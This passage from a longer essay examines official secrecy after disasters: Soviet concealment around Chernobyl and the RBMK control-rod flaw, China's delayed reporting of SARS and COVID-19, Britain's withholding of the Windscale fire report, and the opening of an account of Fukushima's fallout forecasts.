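It is harder to establish why the director's report was so wrong. He may have feared for his job. He also had few instruments that could measure such high levels, and he may not have believed the worst readings. Neither explanation fully excuses the local authorities. Vladimir Gubarev, who wrote to the Central Committee in secret after the accident, said that the radiation in Pripyat was clear within an hour and that local officials were paralysed without orders from Moscow. Civil defence officers pressed for the population to be informed promptly,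 according to *Political Fallout* (2017), a study of the emergency response. Some people in the reporting chain therefore had better information than their superiors acted on.

By Monday's meeting, the excuse no longer applied. The Politburo heard that radiation stood at 1,000 roentgen near the reactor and 230 milliroentgen in the town of Pripyat. If these were hourly rates, as such readings usually are, someone standing outdoors in the town would have reached the current US annual limit for radiation workers in about a day. Ryzhkov added that the cloud had reached Vilnius, the Lithuanian capital, on Sunday, so the leaders knew it had travelled hundreds of kilometres towards the Baltic.

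In the published record of the meeting, nobody proposed warning the countries in the cloud's path. Gromyko suggested sending special information to "our friends", meaning allied states, because they bought Soviet nuclear equipment. Gorbachev answered that the Soviet public should be told first. The public then received the TASS notice, which left out the readings and gave no advice on how to avoid exposure.

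The evidence of concealment gets stronger with each week. The Los Angeles Times (1986) had already concluded by June, from published Soviet sources, that the Politburo had known more than it disclosed. On 8 May the Health Ministry raised the population's permitted radiation exposure tenfold, and up to fiftyfold in special cases. On 21 May a deputy health minister told Ukrainian doctors to record a nervous disorder, with no mention of radioactivity, for patients who had been exposed to radiation but did not have acute radiation sickness. Raising exposure limits in an emergency can be a legitimate choice when every option is bad, but no medical reason explains the false diagnoses.

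### What the operators did not know

Earlier secrecy had helped cause the accident. The reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet type that used water for cooling and graphite to sustain the chain reaction. Because water absorbs some of the neutrons that keep the reaction going, the reaction could speed up when the water boiled into steam, which then made more steam. At low power, this effect could become uncontrollable.

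Operators slowed the reactor by lowering control rods into it. A length of graphite hung below the absorbing part of most rods. When a rod was fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As the rod came down, the graphite displaced that water. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water does, so the reaction at the bottom of the core sped up before the absorber arrived.

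This mattered little if enough rods were already partly inserted. On the night of the test, the operators had raised nearly all of them. The rules required them to keep the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the core, and they had about eight. Later calculations found that, with the equivalent of seven, an emergency shutdown would increase the reaction for the first eight seconds. An operator pressed the shutdown button at 1:23:40, and alarms for a runaway increase in power went off three seconds later.

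Engineers had measured the flaw in late 1983, while starting up a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and the Chernobyl reactor that later exploded. The chief designer informed the other RBMK stations and announced limits on how many rods operators could fully withdraw, according to the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a reassessment known as INSAG-7. But nobody imposed the limits, and the matter was apparently forgotten. The operators still thought the 15-rod minimum was meant to keep power evenly spread through the core. Bryukhanov, who had run the Chernobyl plant since 1970, told the Politburo that he had not known the reason for the minimum.

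An earlier warning came on 30 November 1975, when a fuel channel ruptured in an RBMK reactor at the Leningrad nuclear power station and released radioactivity. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect, but in May 1976 a ministry commission set up after the accident called for a faster shutdown system, which suggests that its members understood that the design was at fault. The managers of other RBMK plants never heard the real causes. "We did not know that in 1975 something similar had happened", Bryukhanov said.

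In 1982, an accident at the Chernobyl plant released radiation. The authorities covered it up with measures "to prevent panic and provocative rumors", in the words of a KGB report quoted in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Unsealed Soviet Archives Reveal Cover-ups at Chernobyl Plant Before Disaster* (2021).

Secrecy was only part of the problem. One ministry built the reactors and another ran them, so each could treat the other's failures as outside its responsibility. When Gorbachev asked who was responsible for 104 failures at Chernobyl in five years, the builders' deputy minister, Alexander Meshkov, replied that the station belonged to the Energy Ministry. Meshkov's superior, Efim Slavsky, had been the minister in charge of Mayak in 1957. Many engineers who knew about the problem with the rods believed that the dangerous conditions would never arise. A frank circular might not have changed their minds,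 but an operator who knew that the shutdown button could raise the reactor's power would have had a strong reason to keep more rods in the core.

### The half-candid report to the IAEA

On 3 July 1986 Shcherbina gave the Politburo his commission's findings, which appear in the National Security Archive's *CC CPSU Politburo Session* (1986). He put most of the blame on the operators, but he also described serious design flaws, including the effect of the control rods as they start to enter the core. He called RBMK reactors "potentially dangerous" and proposed building no new stations of that type beyond six reactors already under construction. Experts had warned the commission that an international inspection would leave the design "ostracized".

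The public account was much narrower. That month the KGB circulated a list of 26 secret topics related to the accident, starting with information that revealed its true causes. On 19 July the Politburo publicly blamed gross negligence and announced that four officials had lost their posts, the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported. Days earlier, a Soviet expert had said the country would keep building such reactors, according to Papers Past's *‘Gross breaches’ caused accident*.

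Soviet scientists presented their account to the IAEA in Vienna from 25 to 29 August. It was remarkably open by Soviet standards. They took foreign experts through the sequence of events, handed over reactor data and acknowledged that the reactor could become unstable as its water boiled. But they left out the control-rod flaw. They had based their working paper on the government commission's conclusions, and Shcherbina had described the flaw to the Politburo seven weeks earlier, so the omission was not due to ignorance.

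They also accused the operators of breaking rules that did not exist. In the week after the meeting, Soviet experts said the rules forbade sustained operation below 700 megawatts of thermal power. The rules should have included this limit but did not.

The IAEA's advisory group found the Soviet explanation plausible and did not look for alternatives. Western nuclear companies had little reason to question it further, because they were trying to convince the public in their own countries that such an accident could not happen there. Nuclear Engineering International describes how their spokesmen pointed to the differences between the RBMK and Western reactors, but also repeated the Soviet emphasis on human error.

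The omission came to light when some analysts working with the Soviet data could not reproduce the published power surge from boiling alone. They looked for another mechanism and arrived at the control rods. Soviet experts acknowledged the rods' effect in 1987, again in Vienna.

INSAG-7, published in November 1992, drew on two later Soviet inquiries and moved much of the blame to the reactor's design and the weak regulation around it. Several supposed violations had been permitted, or even required by the test plan. The advisory group found it "reprehensible" that the rod flaw had been known for so long without anyone correcting it. But it did not clear the operators, who had begun the test at 200 megawatts instead of the planned 700 and changed the procedure on the spot. Nobody knows exactly what started the surge, but the group judged that the rods' descent was "probably a decisive contributory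 factor".

### What the silence cost

The clearest avoidable harm came from contaminated milk. The explosion released iodine-131, which settled on pasture and passed through cows into their milk. The thyroid gland collects iodine, and because a child's gland is small, the same amount of milk gives it a much higher dose than an adult's. People can reduce the dose by avoiding fresh milk for some weeks, since iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days. They can also take tablets of ordinary iodine before exposure or within hours of it, so that the gland is already full and absorbs less of the radioactive kind. Officials could hardly recommend either measure without revealing the danger, and in many contaminated places the tablets came late or not at all.

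Alla Yaroshinskaya, a journalist and member of parliament who copied the Politburo group's secret minutes in 1991, quotes the Soviet deputy prosecutor general in her essay in the National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019). He told her that about 1.5 million people, including 160,000 children under seven, had been living in the area with the heaviest iodine contamination. He said thyroid doses exceeded 100 rem in 17% of the children and 2% of the adults.

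He also reported that farms in the contaminated zones had produced 47,500 tons of meat and 2 million tons of milk contaminated above the permitted limits between 1986 and 1989. A document attached to the August 1986 minutes recommended distributing contaminated meat around the country and mixing it into sausages and tinned meat, with one part contaminated meat to ten parts clean. Dilution reduced the dose to each person but exposed many more people, who had no chance to refuse.

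No estimate of the death toll separates deaths caused by the silence from deaths caused by the explosion, and even the totals vary widely. A United Nations study in 2005 attributed fewer than 50 deaths directly to radiation by then and expected about 4,000 among clean-up workers and evacuees, while Greenpeace estimated 200,000 deaths between 1990 and 2004.

People also stopped believing the government when it told the truth. It correctly said that two people had died on the first day, but a US government memo called the figure "preposterous" and claimed that the whole intelligence community agreed. Police informants in Ukrainian cities heard people talk of up to 600 deaths. Three weeks after the accident, *Pravda*, the party newspaper, conceded that a shortage of information had added to public anxiety, which Gromyko had wanted to avoid. By 1989, distrust of Soviet scientists was so widespread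 that the Health Ministry could not persuade people in the affected regions that the effects were small.

Openness would not have prevented all of this. A Swedish government report found that the public was sometimes dissatisfied "in spite of complete openness", because the advice changed as new measurements came in and the units were confusing. But Swedish authorities could ban certain products and test food for radioactive caesium within days, and people knew why.

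### The Notification Convention

On 26 September 1986 states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which requires a state to warn other countries "forthwith" of a release that may cross a border. The state must first report what happened, when and exactly where. It must then promptly supply what it knows about the cause, the amount and make-up of the release, the weather, radiation measurements and the protective steps it has taken or plans. It must also update this information as events develop and answer reasonable requests for more.

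Had the convention been in force at the time of Chernobyl, it would have required the Soviet Union to report nearly everything that the TASS notice left out. It would have helped less on the first day, when Moscow did not know that the reactor was open to the sky. The duty to report would arguably have begun the night before Pripyat's evacuation, more than a day and a half before the notice. The convention sets no penalty for a state that stays silent, and it does not require anyone to disclose design flaws, such as the one in the control rods, before an accident.

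The convention covers any nuclear reactor, wherever it is, including military ones, as well as fuel plants, waste stores, the transport of nuclear fuel and waste, and certain uses of radioactive materials. It does not cover nuclear weapons, so a government can lawfully stay silent if one of its warheads burns in a crash and scatters plutonium across a border. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states, including the Soviet Union, declared that they intended to report weapons accidents too, but these declarations were voluntary, and a government that kept its word would expose part of its arsenal.

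## China's reporting of SARS and COVID-19

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) emerged in southern China in late 2002, and COVID-19 emerged in the central Chinese city of Wuhan in late 2019. Coronaviruses cause both diseases. SARS killed more than 700 people, while WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025) puts the death toll of COVID-19 at 20 million or more. After SARS, China built an electronic system that let hospitals report cases directly to the national government. But in January 2020, officials still withheld information that people in China and abroad needed. In both outbreaks, local doctors noticed the new disease within weeks, and much of the delay came after they reported it.

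### SARS spreads from Guangdong

The earliest known SARS patient fell ill in mid-November 2002 in Foshan, a city in Guangdong province. By mid-December local health staff had noticed the "strange disease", and on 2 January 2003 a team of experts in another city, Heyuan, diagnosed a viral infection. Health ministry experts reached the province on 20 January. According to a chapter on the politics of the epidemic in the Institute of Medicine's *Learning from SARS* (2004), the provincial health bureau received an investigation report marked "top secret" a week later. Only top provincial health officials could open it, and for three days none of them was available. The bureau then sent hospitals a bulletin, but few health workers saw it because most were on holiday for the Chinese New Year.

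Chinese law made such secrecy routine. According to ChinaFile's *How the Chinese Spread SARS*, the health ministry and the state secrets bureau issued a rule in 1996 that classified "highest level infectious diseases" as "highly secret" from their first occurrence until the day of an official announcement. The Institute of Medicine chapter describes a broader rule, which covered any infectious disease until the ministry or a body it had authorised announced it. Doctors and journalists who spoke first risked punishment for leaking state secrets, and provincial governments needed the ministry's permission to publicise an epidemic. Atypical pneumonia was also not among the illnesses that the law on infectious diseases required officials to report, so local officials had no legal duty to report the new disease and could break the law by announcing it.

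The classification stopped Guangdong's health officials from discussing the outbreak with officials in other provinces or Hong Kong. On 21 February a doctor who had treated patients in Guangzhou, the provincial capital, checked into the Metropole Hotel in Hong Kong while ill. He infected other guests, who carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. When the military's 301 Hospital in Beijing admitted northern China's first SARS patient on 2 March, its doctors had little information about the disease.

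Sharing the secret report might not have prevented this, because it did not mention that the disease seemed highly contagious or call for strict precautions. By the end of February, nearly half of Guangzhou's 900 patients were health workers, so the province was failing to protect even the people who knew most about the outbreak.

People in Guangdong heard of a "deadly flu" through text messages on 8 February. Three days later, provincial officials held press conferences, reported 305 cases and admitted that they had no effective drug. Guangzhou's government announced the same day that the illness was "comprehensively" under control.

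Accounts differ on how WHO learned of the outbreak. According to the Institute of Medicine chapter, the ministry informed WHO around 7 February, before the press conferences. The Transparency Policy Project's *Disclosing International Infectious Disease Outbreaks to Protect Public Health* reports that phone messages and ProMED, an email network for outbreak reports, led WHO to question the Chinese government, which then acknowledged the outbreak. The openness was brief. On 23 February the provincial propaganda bureau halted news coverage of the disease after some reports had questioned the government's handling of it, and China shared little with WHO until early April.

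### The cover-up in Beijing

The National People's Congress, China's legislature, met in March 2003 to install a new government. Nieman Reports' *Medical Reporting* describes how state media had been running many confidence-building stories about the change of leadership. SARS was spreading through Beijing, but the city authorities hid its extent from the public and from Communist Party leaders. In early March, military hospitals briefed their staff on the danger and told them not to publicise it, for fear of disturbing the congress.

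The health ministry could not easily find out for itself how far SARS had spread. The army ran 16 of Beijing's 175 hospitals and withheld their SARS figures from the ministry until mid-April. The city government refused the ministry's help, which its rank allowed it to do. WHO's experts waited eight days after arriving for permission to visit Guangdong, and could not inspect Beijing's military hospitals until 9 April.

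On 2 April WHO advised travellers to avoid Hong Kong and Guangdong, the first time in its 55-year history it had done so. The same day China's cabinet declared SARS "under effective control", based on a briefing from the health ministry. The health minister, Zhang Wenkang, repeated this at a news conference and promised that China was safe.

Jiang Yanyong, a retired surgeon at 301 Hospital, knew this was false. He emailed two television stations, accusing the minister of lying. Neither station followed up, but Time magazine published his account on its website on 9 April. Time also reported that hospitals in Beijing had hidden SARS patients from WHO's inspectors, driving some of the patients around the city in ambulances until the visit was over.

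On 17 April the Politburo's Standing Committee, the party's highest body, warned officials against covering up cases and demanded accurate daily figures. Three days later Zhang and the mayor of Beijing lost their posts. Chinese leaders apologised that month for their failures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *SARS, Avian Flu, and Other Challenges*. By the end of May the authorities had disciplined nearly 1,000 officials over their response to the epidemic.

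China's leaders were partly deceived by their subordinates, as Gorbachev had been on the first day of Chernobyl. Officials at every level distorted what they told their superiors because a problem in their area could keep them from being promoted. But this excuses only part of the delay, because the ministry had known about the outbreak since January and the provincial government had weighed the harm that publicity might do to the local economy. Ignorance also contributed. On 18 February the chief virologist of the national disease-control centre blamed the outbreak on chlamydia, a type of bacteria, after examining only two samples.

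The punishments also gave officials a stronger reason to lie about the next outbreak, since they could expect to lose their jobs over it. Local leaders now had to sign pledges making them personally responsible for SARS cases in their area, whatever the state of their hospitals. When senior leaders demanded fewer cases, the number reported soon fell.

### The reforms after SARS

Before SARS, news of an outbreak passed through several levels of local government before reaching Beijing, and any of them could hold it back. The new internet-based system let hospitals report suspected cases directly to the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC) and the health ministry. The government also invested 6.8 billion yuan, about $850 million, in a three-tiered network of disease-control centres.

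China's investigation of SARS improved quickly. When the virus passed from animals to people again at the end of 2003, Chinese scientists found it in 14 of 18 animals they tested at a market in Guangdong. During 2004 they visited farms in the 12 provinces that supplied the market with civets, the cat-like animals they suspected of carrying the virus, and took more than 1,000 samples. WHO's advisers note that this work characterised the viruses well enough for scientists to reconstruct how the virus changed as it adapted to people.

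Rules on public speech changed much less. Regulations issued on 12 May 2003 required officials to report health emergencies promptly and truthfully, but gave the public no equivalent right to be informed. On the same day, a Beijing newspaper warned that people who spread "rumours" about SARS could go to prison for up to five years. Police investigated 107 cases of such rumours spread by phone or internet.

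Outside China, SARS prompted states to accept the broad duty to notify in the International Health Regulations of 2005. But the National Research Council's *Sustaining Global Surveillance and Response to Emerging Zoonotic Diseases* (2009) describes how businesses that had seen the losses from SARS pressed East Asian veterinary services to delay announcing an outbreak of bird flu. Indonesia had unofficially detected the virus in August 2003 but did not declare it until 25 January 2004. Vietnam, Laos, Thailand and Cambodia also declared outbreaks that month, but the timing is very unlikely to reflect when the virus arrived in each country. Weak laboratories also contributed to these delays.

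### Wuhan, December 2019

The first officially recorded COVID-19 patient developed symptoms on 8 December 2019. By 27 December, doctors at several Wuhan hospitals had reported pneumonia of unknown cause to local disease-control centres. That day Vision Medicals, a company in Guangzhou, identified a new coronavirus in a sample from one of the patients. These dates come from *A chronology of the COVID-19 outbreak in Wuhan, China* (Oxford University Press, 2024), adapted from a book by Dali Yang. On 29 December, Dr Zhang Jixian and her hospital reported seven cases to the city and provincial health commissions. The first three were members of one family with no known connection to the Huanan Seafood Market, which investigators soon suspected was the source.

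The next day, Wuhan's health commission sent hospitals urgent notices that asked them to report similar cases and demanded secrecy. The notices leaked online. Medical workers in the city, including the ophthalmologist Li Wenliang, were also exchanging messages about the cases in chat groups, according to the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China*.

On 1 January 2020, Wuhan's police announced that they had punished eight "rumormongers" for claiming that SARS or a similar coronavirus was causing the pneumonia. National television broadcast the news the next day. On 3 January, police made the doctor Li Wenliang sign a reprimand for spreading false statements. He had told colleagues that the disease was SARS and warned them to be careful. He was wrong about the disease, but the virus was a close relative of the SARS virus and his warning was sound. Li caught COVID-19 and died in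 February. An official inquiry later found the reprimand improper, and the police withdrew it.

WHO learned of the outbreak from public sources rather than a formal notification. On 31 December, its office in China noticed a press release about "viral pneumonia" on the Wuhan health commission's website, according to Channels TV's *Ten Key Moments in WHO's Covid-19 Response* (2021). The same day, WHO's epidemic intelligence staff saw a media report on ProMED.

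The ProMED report had begun with one of the leaked notices. According to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Who Knew What When*, a Chinese business reporter called the health commission's hotline to verify the notice, and ProMED picked up the reporter's story within hours. The newspaper Dawn reported that WHO later updated its chronology to make clear that its own office, not the Chinese government, had raised the first alert.

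Officials in Wuhan told the public about the COVID-19 outbreak on 31 December 2019, 23 days after the first recorded patient fell ill. In the SARS outbreak, the first public notice took about 12 weeks. The Wuhan notice disclosed 27 cases of viral pneumonia but did not mention a coronavirus. WHO asked China for information on 1 January and received it on 3 January, although the International Health Regulations require a first reply within 24 hours.

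### What officials knew in January 2020

On 1 January 2020, an official of the National Health Commission, the successor to the health ministry, told the Wuhan Institute of Virology not to release any test results, data or conclusions about the outbreak. Two days later the commission ordered laboratories to hand their samples to designated institutes or destroy them, and barred them from publishing without permission. It later defended the order on biosafety grounds. Biosafety is a fair reason to remove an unknown virus from ordinary laboratories, but it does not explain the restriction on publishing.

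Over the next two weeks, the gap widened between what health officials told one another and what they told the public:

| Date | Inside the health system | What the public heard |
|---|---|---|
| 5 January | Zhang Yongzhen's team in Shanghai obtained the whole genome and warned the National Health Commission of the danger | 59 cases, with "no clear evidence" of spread between people |
| 6–11 January | China CDC activated a Level II emergency response | 41 confirmed cases, with no newly infected patients found after 3 January |
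| 14–15 January | The commission held a confidential national teleconference and sent the provinces 63 pages of instructions; China CDC moved to Level I | A low risk of sustained spread between people |
| 18 January | Revised instructions admitted that the outbreak was spreading and that more patients had no link to the market | Four more confirmed cases in Wuhan |

Laboratories everywhere needed the genome to design tests and vaccines. Zhang's team released it on 11 January through a colleague in Australia, six days after obtaining it, and China officially posted sequences the next day. WHO's advisers believe that other laboratories may have had partial or even full sequences in December.

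On 13 January Thailand confirmed the first case outside China, in a traveller from Wuhan. The commission's instructions of 15 January gave the provinces five hours from receipt to act. The same day it told WHO that the risk was low, and WHO passed this on to the rest of the world. The commission did add that "limited human-to-human transmission cannot be ruled out", but a foreign health ministry could not have guessed from this statement that China had just moved to its highest level of emergency response.

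On the evening of 20 January 2020, Zhong Nanshan, a respected lung specialist, confirmed on national television that the COVID-19 virus was spreading between people and had infected 14 medical staff. At about 2:30 a.m. on 23 January, Wuhan announced that it would close its exits at 10 a.m. About 500,000 people left the city between the announcement and the closure.

### Local fear, central control or scientific doubt

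Wuhan's leaders had the same motive to hide bad news as Beijing's in 2003. The city and its province held their annual political meetings between 6 and 17 January, and the city announced no new cases between 11 and 18 January. Huang judges in *China's Public Health Response to the COVID-19 Outbreak* that local leaders and health authorities played a more prominent role in creating this crisis than in the SARS outbreak.

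Local concealment cannot explain the delay for most of January, however. National experts were in Wuhan by 31 December, and the city published its first notice with national approval. National officials also issued the order on research data, held the teleconference and reassured WHO. Xi Jinping gave instructions on the outbreak at a Politburo Standing Committee meeting on 7 January, but the government has not published them, so outsiders cannot tell how serious he thought it was. The Congressional Research Service found little public evidence that top leaders saw containment as a high priority before 20 January.

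Some of the scientific uncertainty was real. Doctors were seeing pneumonia during influenza season, had no approved test for the new virus at first, and did not yet know that many infected people had mild symptoms or none. When a patient died on 7 January, an expert panel could agree only that he had died of pneumonia.

But officials also made it harder to resolve the uncertainty. The case definition of 30 December covered only people who had been exposed to the market, and their family members, so it excluded anyone who had caught the virus from a stranger elsewhere. From 4 January, the city allowed only patients with a link to the market to transfer to its designated hospital for the disease. The narrow definition removed much of the evidence that would have shown the virus spreading from person to person, although starting with one is sensible when investigators suspect a single source.

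Doctors had early evidence that the virus spread between people. On 3 January, staff at Zhongnan Hospital in Wuhan identified three infected members of one family, none of whom had visited the market. Investigators later reviewed 174 patients who had fallen ill in December and found that 44.6% of those with available information had no history of exposure to any market. The statement that there was "no clear evidence" was at best based on a search that had excluded many of the relevant patients.

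Scientific doubt explains some of the hesitation in the first days of January, and fear of blame probably explains much of Wuhan's conduct. Neither explains why, from 14 to 20 January, the public and WHO heard that the risk was low while the national commission was preparing the provinces for an epidemic. Officials may have wanted to prepare hospitals before causing alarm, but people in Wuhan went on travelling and gathering for the Lunar New Year.

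### China's account and the outside inquiries

The Chinese government maintains that it acted openly and responsibly. In a June 2020 white paper, it said that it had regularly updated WHO and other countries since 3 January and had shared the virus's genome promptly. The comparison with SARS partly supports this defence, because scientists outside China could start work on a COVID-19 vaccine within two weeks of Wuhan's first notice. The white paper's account is much weaker on human-to-human spread, because the updates left out what the commission was telling the provinces.

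WHO's member states asked for an independent review in May 2020. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021) calls for taking stock "honestly, but without blame or rancour". The panel concluded that formal notification and the recognition of human-to-human spread could both have come sooner. It also concluded that WHO could have declared an international emergency on 22 January 2020 instead of 30 January, and that many governments wasted February waiting to see whether the virus would reach them.

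In June 2025, a separate group of 27 experts, the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO), reported to WHO that the available evidence best supports a natural origin, with the virus passing to people from bats or through another animal. The group could not rule out a laboratory accident because it lacked much of the information it needed. China had not provided hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold at Wuhan's markets, or information on work and safety conditions at the city's laboratories, according to WHO (2025).

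China's withholding of this information does not show which explanation is true. Laboratory records could reveal an accident, but records of the animal trade could also embarrass the government because, according to SAGO, Chinese law prohibited the sale of wildlife in such markets. After the second SARS outbreak, Chinese scientists tested the farms that supplied the market. SAGO received no comparable results for farms that traded with Wuhan before December 2019.

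Other governments also held back information. SAGO lacked access to key intelligence reports from the United States and Germany, according to Health Policy Watch's *Animal Source Most Likely Origin of SARS-CoV2 But Findings Inconclusive*. Three members, including the Chinese member, asked SAGO to leave their names off its report, and a fourth resigned. CGTN's *China's NHC denies part of WHO panel's assessment on COVID-19 origins* (2025) reported that China's National Health Commission rejected part of the report and complained of "manipulation and influence from certain countries and individuals". The commission added that SAGO had found no new evidence and had not contradicted the joint study that WHO and China published in 2021.

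### What earlier action might have saved

The best-known estimate of the harm caused by delay comes from Lai, Ruktanonchai and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions to contain COVID-19 in China*. They modelled the epidemic in mainland China, using anonymised data on people's movements to simulate how daily travel spread the virus between cities. They checked the results against reported cases, then varied the timing of China's measures in the model: finding and isolating patients, restricting travel and reducing contact between people.

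The model estimated 114,325 cases by 29 February 2020, with half of the simulations falling between 76,776 and 164,576. The University of Southampton's *Early and combined interventions crucial in tackling Covid-19 spread in China* (2020) reports that acting one week earlier would have reduced the number of cases by 66%, two weeks earlier by 86% and three weeks earlier by 95%. Acting a week later would have tripled the number. Timing had such a large effect because each infected person in Wuhan was passing the virus to two to four others.

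Acting one week earlier was the most realistic of these alternatives. China closed Wuhan on 23 January. Three weeks earlier, on 2 January, scientists had not yet published a genome and doctors knew of only a few dozen patients. No government would have sealed off a large city on that evidence. One week earlier would have been 16 January, two days after the confidential teleconference. The 66% reduction, or about 75,000 fewer cases, is therefore the fairest measure of the delay's effect within China.

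Lai and colleagues based that figure on case counts from the websites of health authorities and from a Chinese news service, so gaps in the official counts affect it. They modelled the effect of earlier action, which an earlier announcement would not have guaranteed. A warning on 14 January might have led people to avoid crowds without persuading the government to close the city.

The model also does not estimate how many deaths earlier action would have prevented in the rest of the world. Fewer infected travellers would have given other countries more time, but many used the weeks after Wuhan's lockdown poorly.

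### Why direct reporting did not prevent the delay

The electronic system was supposed to get news of an outbreak to Beijing before local officials could stop it. But George Gao, the director of China CDC, learned of the Wuhan cases from social media late on 30 December. Doctors had reported their patients to local disease-control centres and health commissions, where officials could decide what to do with the information. They may have done this partly because the electronic system was based on named diseases, so it worked best when doctors knew what a patient had, and these doctors did not.

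Political interference also affected the reporting system itself. On 9 January, Zhongnan Hospital used it to report two cases, as the post-SARS reforms required. The system confirmed receipt, but the cases then disappeared from it. The available record does not show who removed them.

Getting reports to Beijing faster could not have solved the whole problem. The national authorities knew about the outbreak by 31 December, and the reporting system did not affect whether they would then tell the public or WHO. The reforms had let hospitals report directly to the national government, but they had not protected doctors such as Li Wenliang who warned their colleagues, or allowed laboratories to publish dangerous findings without permission. The Institute of Medicine chapter had warned in 2004 that, without political change, China was likely to repeat "the same pattern of cover-up and inaction".

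## Windscale and Fukushima, two delays by democratic governments

The British government in 1957 and the Japanese government in 2011 both held back information after a reactor accident, and in each case an ally learned things that the public did not. Both countries had opposition parties, independent courts and a press that could embarrass ministers, whereas the Soviet and Chinese governments faced no competitive elections and controlled most of what newspapers printed.

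### The fire and the milk ban

Windscale, on the coast of north-west England, had two reactors that made plutonium for British nuclear weapons. Fans blew air through each reactor's core of uranium and graphite and out of a 400-foot chimney. Neutrons striking the graphite left energy stored in it, which the staff had to release every so often. They switched off the fans, let the chain reaction warm the core, then stopped the reaction and left the graphite to give off its heat over several days.

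In early October 1957, less than two weeks after the explosion at Kyshtym, the staff heated one of the cores a second time to finish the job. They had done this before without trouble. Lord Mills, the minister of power, explained in a debate that this time they did it too soon and too fast (Hansard, 1957). At least one cartridge in the core failed, and its contents slowly oxidised and started a fire. The staff discovered it on the afternoon of 10 October, fought it all night and brought it under control with water the next morning.

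Radioactive iodine settled on the pastures. The authorities restricted milk from an area that grew to about 200 square miles, and farmers had to destroy their milk for several weeks. The restrictions gave children in the area protection that many Soviet children did not get after Chernobyl. They also made the accident public, so the government could not have denied it.

The warning was still slow and incomplete. According to Hansard, an MP who had visited the area complained in the Commons on 29 October that many hours had passed before the public knew anything. Lord Rea, who lived close to the plant, received a letter from a pensioner who did not dare cut a cabbage in the garden. Rea said the fear lasted for days and was unnecessary.

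### Macmillan and the American agreement

The Atomic Energy Authority, the state body that ran Windscale, appointed a committee of inquiry under Sir William Penney, who led Britain's nuclear weapons work. The committee interviewed 37 people in nine days, according to the published edition of its *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile*. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan received the report on 29 October.

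The Penney report reached Macmillan just after he returned from Washington, where President Eisenhower had agreed to ask Congress to change a 1946 law that had ended the wartime sharing of nuclear secrets with Britain. Brown describes the law's origins in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*. Lorna Arnold, the official historian of Britain's nuclear programme, later found Macmillan's copy of the report in the Downing Street files. His private secretary had told him it was too technical to be worth reading, but Macmillan had annotated every page in red. Arnold told Barnaby (1998), in *No stranger to fall-out*, that Macmillan feared the accident would help the Americans who opposed cooperation.

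Macmillan told his cabinet that publishing the report would not be in the public interest, and officials recalled the copies in circulation. When the papers became public in January 1988, the Authority's secretary, Mark Baker, said that guidance from "a high political level" had mainly concerned how full disclosure would look to the Americans. But the Los Angeles Times' *British Nuclear Accident Cover-up Stirs Controversy* also reported that a visiting US atomic energy team had received information from the original inquiry. The government may still have been worried about the American reaction, because specialists in Washington could know about Windscale's failings without endangering the agreement as long as Congress and the newspapers did not find out.

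Macmillan had other reasons for discretion. He told MPs that he wanted to maintain the "tremendous, unique reputation" of Britain's nuclear scientists, and an opposition member reminded him how much the country hoped to earn by exporting power stations. *Windscale accident papers released*, a 1988 radio report catalogued by Learning on Screen, highlighted warnings that the Penney report would damage public confidence in the industry. But Arnold and Baker both treat concern about the Americans as the main reason, and the timing supports them.

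Macmillan withheld the Penney report deliberately, for diplomatic gain. He had its findings, so confusion doesn't explain the delay. Fear of panic doesn't either, because the people of Cumberland already knew about the fire and by most accounts had stayed calm. Britain and the United States signed their agreement on 3 July 1958. Hansard (1958) records that the British government published a final technical report on the accident the same day, which may be a coincidence. But it kept the Penney report secret for almost 30 more years, long after the vote in Congress. By then the report could stay secret without a strong reason, as long as nobody had a reason to release it early.

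### What the White Paper left out

On 8 November 1957, four weeks after the fire, the government published a White Paper, an official statement to Parliament. Macmillan promised "the fullest possible information" and described the paper as a less technical version of the Penney report, prepared by Penney's own committee. According to Hansard, he also assured MPs that nothing suggested significant harm to any person, animal or property. By 1988 experts believed that the fire had caused dozens of fatal cancers.

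The White Paper did give the immediate cause, the second heating. It also included a report on the protection of staff and the public, with comments from an independent medical committee. Lord Stonehaven praised the White Paper as "exemplary" and saw no attempt at whitewashing, but he could not compare it with the original.

The White Paper and Penney's report differed most on who was to blame. Penney's committee had criticised the second heating, but it had also found that the operating manual had no section on releasing the stored energy, and it praised the staff for handling the fire promptly and efficiently. The White Paper added a memorandum from the Authority, which attributed the accident partly to poor instruments and partly to "faults of judgment by the operating staff". The Authority did trace these faults to its own weak organisation, and Lord Mills insisted that nobody was blaming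 any individual. Arnold still thought the staff had been treated unfairly. While she was writing her history, a well-known man whom she would not name pressed her to remove that judgement.

Penney himself put some of the blame on the operators, which complicates her complaint. In an interview that November, he attributed the accident to both man and equipment, and spoke of "an error of judgment during a standard operation", according to Reuters (1957). So the Authority did not invent this criticism, but it made the operators' error more prominent while the evidence in their favour stayed in a secret report.

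The government's stated reason for secrecy was also misleading. In the White Paper, quoted in the Hansard record of the Lords debate, Macmillan said that the Penney report dealt with the design and operation of a defence installation and that publishing it would not be "in the national interest". That was a fair reason to withhold some technical passages, but it did not mention Congress, and the public did not learn until 1988 that the Americans had been the main concern.

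### Fallout forecasts that evacuees never saw

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in north-east Japan, and the cores of three reactors melted over the following days. Japan had a computer system for such an emergency, the System for Prediction of Environmental Emergency Dose Information (SPEEDI), which used weather and terrain data to predict where fallout would go. It also needed a figure for how much radioactivity was escaping, but the power failure had cut off the instruments that would have supplied this. SPEEDI's operators therefore assumed a constant release of one unit an hour. Their maps could show which way the plume would travel and where it would be thickest, but not the dose anyone would receive.

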